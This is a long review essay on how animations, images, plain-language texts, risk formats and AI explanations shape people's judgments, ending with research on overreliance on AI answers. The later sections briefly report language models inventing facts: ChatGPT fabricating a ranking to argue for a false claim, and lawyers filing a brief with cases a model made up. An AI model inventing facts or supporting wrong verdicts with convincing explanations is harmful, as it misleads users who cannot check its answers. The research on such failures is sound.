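An accurate animation can still make people judge unfairly. In negligence cases, jurors have to decide what a driver should have foreseen, although they already know there was a crash. Knowing that an event happened tends to make it seem more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* describes a test of this by Neal Roese and colleagues, with 117 students.

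The students learned about road accidents either from animations made for real court cases or from text and diagrams. Some saw only the events leading up to the crash, and others also saw the crash. The researchers asked the second group to ignore the outcome and estimate how likely a crash would have seemed beforehand. The gap between the two groups' estimates, which measures hindsight bias, was more than twice as large with animations as with text and diagrams.

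Roese and colleagues suggest that animations make an event easy to picture, and that people mistake this ease for a sign that they would have predicted it. The animations also showed the road from above, so viewers could see a truck approaching before the driver could.

There was an exception when the animation stopped just before the crash. Students who didn't know the outcome thought a crash was more likely than students who had seen it did. The moving vehicles apparently gave them such a strong impression of where things were heading that they overestimated the risk. Either way, a jury that watches an animation may find it hard to imagine how uncertain the outcome looked to the driver.

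The camera angle can affect whom people blame. In Norris's research, people who watched a crash from overhead were more likely to blame one driver, while those who watched the same crash from inside a car were more likely to blame the other. At least one of the angles must have made people more likely to blame the wrong driver, and jurors who see only one angle have no way to notice this.

Jurors can judge an animation better if they can compare it with other evidence. *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* (Norris, 2014) contrasts two trials. At the Italian trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the murder of Meredith Kercher, prosecutors showed a 20-minute animation with computer-generated figures of the people involved. Nobody could check it against footage because no camera had recorded the killing. Italy's highest court acquitted both defendants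 in 2015. In a Connecticut trial, lawyers combined an animation with real video, so jurors could check part of the animation.

### Photographs and brain images that prove nothing

Some pictures affect people's beliefs without showing anything relevant. In 2012 Eryn Newman and colleagues asked people to judge quickly whether statements were true. One false statement was that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. People were more likely to believe statements that came with a photograph of the subject, even though a photograph of macadamia nuts gives no information about their ancestry.

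Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, some of them unfamiliar. A photograph made people more likely to agree that the celebrity was alive, and it made other people more likely to agree that the celebrity was dead. The photographs can't have been evidence for both claims. They seem to have made people more willing to accept whichever claim they were judging, perhaps because a picture makes it easier to imagine details that fit the claim. Short written descriptions of the celebrities had a similar effect.

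In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that brain images made faulty reasoning more convincing, though this may not be true of all scientific-looking pictures. Students read short articles with flawed arguments, such as a claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities use the same part of the brain. They rated the reasoning more highly when the article included a brain image than when it had a bar chart or no picture.

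Robert Michael and colleagues, including Newman, tried to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, published in 2013. When they combined their data with McCabe and Castel's, the brain image had little or no effect. Scientific-sounding wording may be a bigger problem than the image.

Hafdahl (2016) notes that some researchers have found a bias towards brain images only when people compare one piece of evidence with another. Jurors often have to choose between experts, so an image that adds little to a single expert's testimony could still give that expert an advantage over an opponent without one. But the evidence conflicts, and warnings about the special power of brain images go further than it supports.

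### Comics that explain DNA evidence

Some pictures are meant to teach people how to interpret evidence. In medicine, for example, icon arrays show a risk as rows of small figures. Forensic scientists at the University of Dundee tried comics in the Evidence Chamber, an online mock trial they had created with a group of digital artists. Researchers analysed the discussions of 106 people over 21 performances.

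In the story, police found the defendant's DNA on a light switch in a murder victim's house. Participants watched a video of an expert's testimony, but many didn't understand whether the DNA could have got there without the defendant entering the house. They then read a comic that showed how DNA can pass between people, for example through a handshake, and from a person to an object.

After reading the comic, participants began to consider other explanations. Some pointed out that an acquaintance of the defendant worked at the house and could have carried the DNA there after meeting him. They had learned a fact they could apply to the case themselves, rather than being told whether he was guilty. One participant said, "I would have been lost without the comic books." A few found the comics patronising or too playful for a murder trial, and others had trouble reading text in capital letters.

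The researchers studied what people said and how they voted but didn't test their comprehension. The votes couldn't show whether people judged correctly, because the creators never decided whether the defendant was guilty. It is also unclear how much the pictures mattered, because the expert in the video deliberately spoke quickly and technically, and no comparison group read the same information as plain text. In a British mock-jury study by Summers and Wyler (2022), adding illustrations to an expert's spoken testimony about mitochondrial DNA didn't improve comprehension further.

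Participants might also have learned to doubt DNA evidence too much. Jurors can know that DNA can pass from one person to another without knowing how often this happens, and some participants quickly went from thinking a transfer was possible to thinking it was likely. As with LaBat and colleagues' video, a fuller test would also include stronger evidence, such as a second version of the story in which the defendant had never met anyone who visited the house.

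## What has science communication learned about informing people without overselling?

The comic in the Evidence Chamber gave people one fact about DNA that they could apply themselves, but nobody can learn enough this way to do without experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He also might not be able to understand some of the evidence. After struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubts that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

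Hardwig concludes that people can have good reason to believe something without having evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has the evidence. Asking around about the expert still leaves them dependent on experts, because only other experts can answer. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so refusing to think for oneself is sometimes rational. Hardwig admits that this doesn't help a patient whose doctors disagree.

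### How a novice can choose between two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge between experts: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether they are true. Outsiders can still follow how a debate goes, and if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But a listener who can't judge the answers can only tell that they were given, so an expert can fake this sign by replying confidently to everything. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may just come from coaching.

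Counting experts is easy, but the count can mislead. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones. The endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a listener who started at 50% should now put the chance that it is true at 80%. If an equally good expert reaches the same conclusion independently, the chance rises to about 94%. If the second expert only repeats what the first one said, it stays at 80%, and a hundred more people repeating it wouldn't change that. Goldman shows that a second endorsement adds something only under this condition:

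P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is true) > P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is false)

An expert who follows a colleague 40% of the time, whether the colleague is right or wrong, fails the condition. Laypeople seldom know which experts have copied others, so a company or campaign can collect signatures from people who never examined a claim to make it look better supported.

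Credentials are also a form of agreement, because universities award degrees to people who satisfy those already in the field. Anyone can check whether a degree is real, but it is much harder to check whether people in the field know what they claim to know, and universities can award degrees either way. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

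Laypeople can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman describes a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Some of that gap may exist because companies sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. But experts can hide their funding, and a layperson has little chance of noticing a bias that everyone in the field shares.

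Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. Non-experts can also see whether a repair or a medical treatment has worked. A doctor who keeps choosing the right drug from thousands is unlikely to be guessing.

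Track records are often unavailable, for example to most jurors, and people can fake them by hiding their failures. A swindler could write to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions. The friend who could taste the difference between two colas had an equally good record, but with no hidden failures.

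### Easy texts make readers more confident

These clues don't help readers who don't realise they need an expert. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople arguments for scientific claims, in versions that used either many technical terms or familiar words. Readers found the easy versions more persuasive, trusted their own judgment more after reading them, and were less inclined to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Readers seem to conclude that a topic is simple because they understood a short text about it.

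The effect also occurs with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment by Scharrer's group with 73 German adults. Each imagined that friends had asked about health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read a published article about each claim, two from sources for medical professionals and two from the popular press. Readers found both kinds credible but agreed more with claims backed by the popular articles and felt less need to consult an expert about them.

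Many of these experiments used invented claims so that readers would have no prior knowledge. This design shows clearly that easy writing increases acceptance, but not whether it makes readers worse at telling true claims from false ones. Easy texts were more convincing even when the source was obviously not credible. Labels saying that fact-checkers disputed the content made readers more sceptical, but easy misinformation still persuaded them more than difficult misinformation did.

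Easy writing sways readers less when it contradicts what they already believe. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, studied 43 students who were convinced that people are the main cause of climate change. Easy writing affected their judgment of claims that fitted this belief but not of claims that conflicted with it. The conflict may have made them more careful by reminding them how little they knew about the details.

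Warning people about the easiness effect doesn't seem to help much. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology studies, in either plain language or the original academic wording. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the plain versions as more credible (5.16 against 4.56) and felt better able to judge whether the study was right (3.52 against 3.11). They weren't significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. Some students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect, but it made no detectable difference to any of these ratings.

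Even with plain language, the average confidence rating was below the middle of the scale, so these students were still fairly cautious. Easy writing also doesn't always increase trust. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) varied how easy summaries were to read and how scientific they looked, and found that easiness had no effect on trustworthiness.

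People can't check what they can't understand, so making science harder to read would be a poor solution. In research that Salzmann and colleagues review, plain-language summaries and videos improved comprehension compared with ordinary abstracts. Writers can keep the plain wording and mention what the summary leaves out, but a general warning may not be enough.

### Irrelevant detail and the feeling of understanding

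People can also feel that they understand something when they have received no explanation. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding.

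Some versions of the explanations added that brain scans linked the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake. All three groups (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations. But the irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students. It didn't have this effect on the experts, who liked good explanations less when they included the neuroscience.

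The effect extends beyond neuroscience. In 2016, Emily Hopkins and colleagues found that, across several sciences, people preferred explanations that referred to a more basic level, even when the reference was irrelevant. For example, an irrelevant mention of chemistry could make an explanation in biology more appealing. People who knew more about science were better at telling good explanations from bad. Brain images don't seem to have the same appeal, as *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* also concluded.

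Later research supports the basic finding but suggests that the effect is modest. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect on laypeople. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people for *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024). Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, so it may have made people more lenient without making them worse at telling the two apart.

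More worryingly, the quality of an explanation made little difference to its rating. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some people with years of experience in neuroscience gave the bad explanations two or three points. Väth and colleagues also report classroom ratings from 887 students, who saw only the curse of knowledge example. These students rated good explanations highest when the explanations included no neuroscience. Results varied a lot between year groups, and a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part.

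All of these studies measured satisfaction, not accuracy, as did Gittings and colleagues' experiments with jurors. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features people like in explanations, including greater length, more causes, and a label that adds no information.

One way to find out whether people understand something is to ask them to explain it. In research published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first taught participants what shallow, partial and deep understanding looked like on a seven-point scale. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they next wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

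Participants rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to connect a phone rather than learn about radio waves.

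Realising that they understand a policy less well than they thought doesn't necessarily change people's views on it. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to reproduce this result in three experiments published in 2021. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were just as extreme as before. Asking a lay judge to explain a claim back may therefore expose a gap in understanding without improving the judge's decision.

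### Formats that make people more accurate

Some ways of presenting evidence do improve people's answers. The best known is natural frequencies, which replace percentages with counts of people. Suppose 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

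Many people say about 90%. The answer is easier to find by imagining 1,000 women:

- Ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive.
- The other 990 don't have cancer, and about 89 of them test positive.
- In all, 98 women test positive, and nine of those have cancer, which is about 9%.

Jurors make the same mistake with match probabilities. The counts make the mistake easier to avoid because they already include how rare the disease is. Readers only need to compare nine women with 98, and they can check the sums.

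Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists this problem in percentages, with four possible answers. Only 21% chose the right one, fewer than expected from guessing. After they learned to turn the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the doctors had seen the question before, but repetition alone seems very unlikely to explain so large a change.

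Without training, the benefit is smaller. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of two decades of experiments found that about 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, so three-quarters still got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies. Patrick Weber and colleagues found in 2018 that many people failed partly because they converted the counts back into percentages and then got stuck.

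Icon arrays present the same counts as a grid of small figures. In the screening example, the grid would have 1,000 figures, with nine in one colour for women with cancer who test positive and 89 in another for false alarms. Icon arrays can prevent the common mistake of comparing the number of cases without considering the size of each group. If 5 of 100 people who took a drug died, and 40 of 800 who didn't, both death rates are 5%, so the drug made no difference. Someone who compares only the 5 deaths with the 40 may think it works very well.

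In 2017, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Edward Cokely reviewed 36 publications on visual aids for health risks, covering nearly 28,000 participants. Well-designed aids generally improved understanding, though people who have trouble reading graphs may benefit less. The design matters because an icon array can also persuade. Eric Stone and colleagues found that people would pay more for a safer product when a graph showed only those harmed by the riskier one. Also showing everyone who was unharmed largely removed this effect.

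Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested whether better information would also change people's choices. They designed a drug facts box, a one-page table showing how often a drug helps people and how often it causes side effects, compared with a placebo or another drug. In two randomised trials published in 2009, 450 American adults saw real drug advertisements, half with the usual page of small print and half with a drug facts box in its place.

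One trial, with 231 people, compared two heartburn drugs, one of which was much more effective. The other concerned drugs to prevent heart attacks and strokes, including a statin:

| | Usual small print | Drug facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Knew that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the better heartburn drug | 31% | 68% |
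| Correctly stated how much the statin reduced risk | 9% | 72% |

Most people without the box overestimated the statin's benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more. The box therefore made people less impressed by one drug and more likely to choose another. This is good evidence that it informed them, because a box that only persuaded people to take drugs would have made every drug look better.

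Part of the improvement probably came from the figures themselves, because the usual small print often leaves out how well a drug works. The trials don't show how much of the benefit came from the figures and how much from presenting them in a table. Readers could use the figures to work out which drug was better, but they couldn't check them. If a manufacturer had invented the numbers, the same clear table would have led people to the wrong drug. The format works only if somebody with access to the drug trial data checks the figures, so readers still depend on experts in the way Hardwig described.

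### Should communicators inform or persuade?

Schwartz and colleagues wanted people to choose well, whichever drug that meant. Many public messages instead aim for a particular choice, such as accepting a vaccine. In *Five rules for evidence communication* (*Nature*, 2020), Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues advised scientists to inform people instead of persuading them, to give a balanced account without false balance, to disclose uncertainty, to state how good the evidence is, and to warn people about misinformation before they encounter it.

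Communicators often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty, and there is some basis for this. In two studies from 2015, *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* found that laypeople who recognised a text's findings as tentative also trusted the text less. But the lower trust may be appropriate, because the text's findings came from a single study and readers would have been wrong to trust them completely.

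Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people about uncertainty reduced their trust fairly little. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure, such as an unemployment estimate, reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. A range is also more informative because it shows how far off the figure might be.

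John Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that followed rules like Blastland's. In their 2022 paper, British participants read about either COVID-19 vaccines or nuclear power. Participants found the balanced vaccine message as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the type of message made no difference to whether they intended to get vaccinated. On nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but the persuasive message produced more support. On both subjects, people who began with neutral or negative views trusted the balanced message more.

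The nuclear power result suggests that honesty isn't always the most effective approach. A health official who wants people to do something may get better results with a one-sided message, even if people trust it less. Officials can also have good reasons to persuade. An unvaccinated person can infect others, so vaccination isn't only a private decision, and an epidemic may not leave time for everyone to study the evidence. If the advice is right, a message that gets people to follow it can save lives even if they learn nothing from it.

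In a 2022 paper on health communication, Andrew Oxman and colleagues discuss "masks save lives", a slogan that promotes masks without helping people judge how well they work. They accept that health authorities may sometimes be justified in persuading people, but think the authorities should be open about their reasons and shouldn't distort the evidence. This seems right, because officials can be wrong.

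Messages meant to persuade can also fail to do so. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested messages about a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced their trust in health authorities and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust.

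## Do explanations from AI systems help people catch AI errors?

The person who asks an AI system a question is often the only one who will check the answer, whereas readers of a drug facts box rely on other people to have checked its figures. AI systems usually explain their answers, and researchers have run many experiments on whether these explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong.

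Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer. In 2023, they collected experiments on AI explanations in a table. Each of its 29 entries shows whether people could verify the AI's answer from the explanation, and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

In 21 entries, people couldn't verify the answer and the team didn't do better. Most of these explanations only showed which inputs most affected the AI's prediction, like the highlighted praise in the misclassified film review. In three more entries the team did better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

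Explanations helped in the remaining five studies, which involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two multiple-choice tests where people could interact with the AI. According to Fok and Weld, people could check the explanation in all five.

The table fits their theory perfectly, but they decided themselves which explanations people could check, after the results were public. One of the successes is also doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Weld co-wrote, had listed the trivia study among those where the AI would have done better without people.

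### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues pointed out that earlier experiments had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations, which was far more often than on their own but less often than the AI alone. The explanations may only have persuaded people to follow the AI more often.

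To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and how confident it was, and some groups also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and short arguments, prepared by one of the researchers, for the logic questions.

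On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI did alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't raise accuracy further (88%), and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. People who saw explanations did better when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and logic questions, worse when it was wrong.

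Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task unaided, and seeing such obvious mistakes may have taught them to rely on it less.

Accuracy didn't improve significantly when a researcher, rather than a computer program, chose the highlights. On the logic questions, the researcher had written an argument for every possible answer in the same concise style, so the arguments for wrong answers sounded as good as the arguments for right ones. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers could in principle find the flaw in a wrong argument, but doing so may take about as much work as answering the question.

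### How much work it takes to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit of being right. If checking is no easier than doing the task, people may skip it and accept the AI's answer. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time and highlighted a path to explain its choice. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

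In the first experiment, with 340 people, seeing the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small or medium mazes. In large mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Without it, people could check the AI's answer only by solving the maze themselves, which took a long time.

The researchers then gave another 170 people the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people with no explanation. Both explanations contained the same information, but readers of the written one had to match every step to the maze. This is strong evidence that the effort of checking an explanation matters separately from its content.

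Making the error more obvious helped further. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent. A real AI system would also have trouble offering this kind of help, because marking where the path crosses a wall requires detecting that the answer is wrong.

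### Fact-checking with a language model

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with the Wikipedia passages it had used to write them. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were true. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

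One group saw only the claims, and the others saw different kinds of help. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of claims. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. The explanation took about a minute per claim and the passages about two and a half, so on average the explanation looked like the better tool. The results look different when they are split by whether ChatGPT was right:

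| What people saw | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

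When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

The last two columns are calculated from these averages using the earlier formulas, where H is how often people agreed with ChatGPT when it was right and F is how often they agreed when it was wrong. For people who never saw ChatGPT's verdict, agreement means that their own answer matched it. Every kind of help raised d′, so the explanations gave people some useful information. The differences in d′ between the kinds of help are small, and each group had only 16 people. The difference in c is larger and shows that people who saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation agreed with it much more readily.

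Whether explanations or passages are more useful therefore depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, they would be more accurate with explanations when the model was right more than about 70% of the time, and more accurate with passages when it was right less often. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Those given explanations would still accept about two-thirds of the model's wrong verdicts.

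People who did catch a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers didn't need to know anything about Hughes to see that these facts supported the claim.

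### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and contradictions on a larger scale.

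In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. They also made people more likely to accept right ones, though by less than explanations did.

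People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. For example, if the answer is that Tokyo has hosted more often than Paris, but the explanation lists three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo, a reader can see the problem without looking anything up. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result rests on very few examples. Danry and colleagues similarly found that deceptive explanations were less credible when the stated reason didn't support the conclusion.

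It is less clear why the sources helped. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that people in Kim's experiment opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and they suggest that the links helped mainly by looking credible. But that alone should have led people to accept more of the wrong answers, and they accepted fewer. Kim and colleagues had also made sure that the sources were accurate, which real AI systems often fail to do.

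Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents that the AI had used one click away on the same screen. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third group saw neither. All participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

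This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly change these rates, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. They did reduce how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

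This suggests that explanations are less likely to mislead people who have the evidence in front of them. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Choosing to do more research also isn't quite the same as rejecting the verdict, because a careful person might want more research before using even a correct verdict. People can also misjudge evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people seemed to trust a document more because it contained statistics.

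### Text that makes an answer look complete

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and suggests that sources differ from explanations because they make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In Kim's experiment, people who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

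Length may add to this feeling. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A detailed explanation could give readers more to check, but only if they can check the details.

An explanation can also be too hard to use without being persuasive. In the maze experiments, written directions were no better than no explanation, but they didn't make people accept more wrong answers either. A poor explanation can even make people less likely to agree with a system. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied a system that recognises activities in videos. When its explanations didn't accurately reflect how it worked, people agreed with it less and performed worse than people who saw no explanation.

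Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't necessarily make people follow the AI more. Marusich and colleagues compared neutral explanations with two persuasive styles. They had expected people to follow the AI more as the style became more persuasive, and to become less accurate as a result, but neither happened.

Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it had been right. The text appeared word by word to encourage them to read it. About 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those who saw neutral explanations. Among people who saw the two persuasive styles, 22.5% and 24% were more accurate than the AI, but these lower rates could be due to chance. Extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide, even though the researchers started timing only when the full text was on the screen. Unlike in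 Steyvers's experiment, the explanations had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

### Were these fair tests?

Some of these tasks gave explanations little chance to help. Marusich's participants had to predict whether a student would pass a course from facts such as study time and absences. No explanation could let them verify that prediction, because students with the same study time and absences can get different results. Many of the failures in Fok and Weld's table also come from tasks where people couldn't verify the prediction. These failures show that explanations often don't help with predictions, but not that a checkable explanation would fail.

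This objection applies less well to the logic questions and the fact-checking experiments. The claims about Neptune and Hughes had definite answers, and Wikipedia usually contained the evidence. People still accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts when they saw only its explanation.

Participants also had little to lose, and people may check more carefully when more is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. People accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, but the highlighted path still helped. Bansal and colleagues had also paid a bonus for judging more than 90% of the reviews correctly, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that got 84% right, but their explanations still produced no gain.

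People sometimes fail to check AI output even when the stakes are high. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers risked their reputations, and they could have caught the error by looking up the cases. Perhaps they didn't expect an AI system to invent a case. Incidents like this can't show how often people fail to check, because nobody reports the lawyers who looked up their citations.

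### When following the AI is rational

Accepting an answer without checking isn't always a mistake. In Si's experiment, someone who accepted every verdict from ChatGPT would have been right 78% of the time, more than the average person who read the passages or the explanations. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person may even follow an AI that is less accurate than they are, because working out the answer takes effort. In their model, a person should accept the AI's answer if

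P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 4 pence, a wrong one costs 2 pence, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. If the reward and penalty were a hundred times larger, the term would be less than a fifth of a percentage point, and the person should almost always rely on whoever is more accurate.

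A choice that is rational for the person making it can still be bad for someone else, as with the workers in Huang and colleagues' model.

In Holstein and colleagues' model, people can only accept the answer or work it out alone. A good explanation also lets people check the answer with less effort than it would take to find it. The highlighted path made this possible in the large mazes, and people who had it accepted fewer wrong answers without any change in their pay.

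### Getting people to think for themselves

Another approach is to make people think before they rely on the AI. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. An interface might, for example, make people wait for the AI's explanation or give their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people in the experiment followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by asking its users might well choose a less effective one.

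Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. These people were right more often than those who saw only one explanation when ChatGPT's original verdict was wrong (56% vs 35%), but less often when it was right (73% vs 87%). ChatGPT could argue well for false claims by inventing facts. For example, it correctly ranked a baseball manager fifth for career wins when arguing against a claim, but ranked the same manager third when arguing for it. Jury researchers would see this pattern as more like scepticism than sensitisation, because people's ability to tell ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones (d′) hardly changed.

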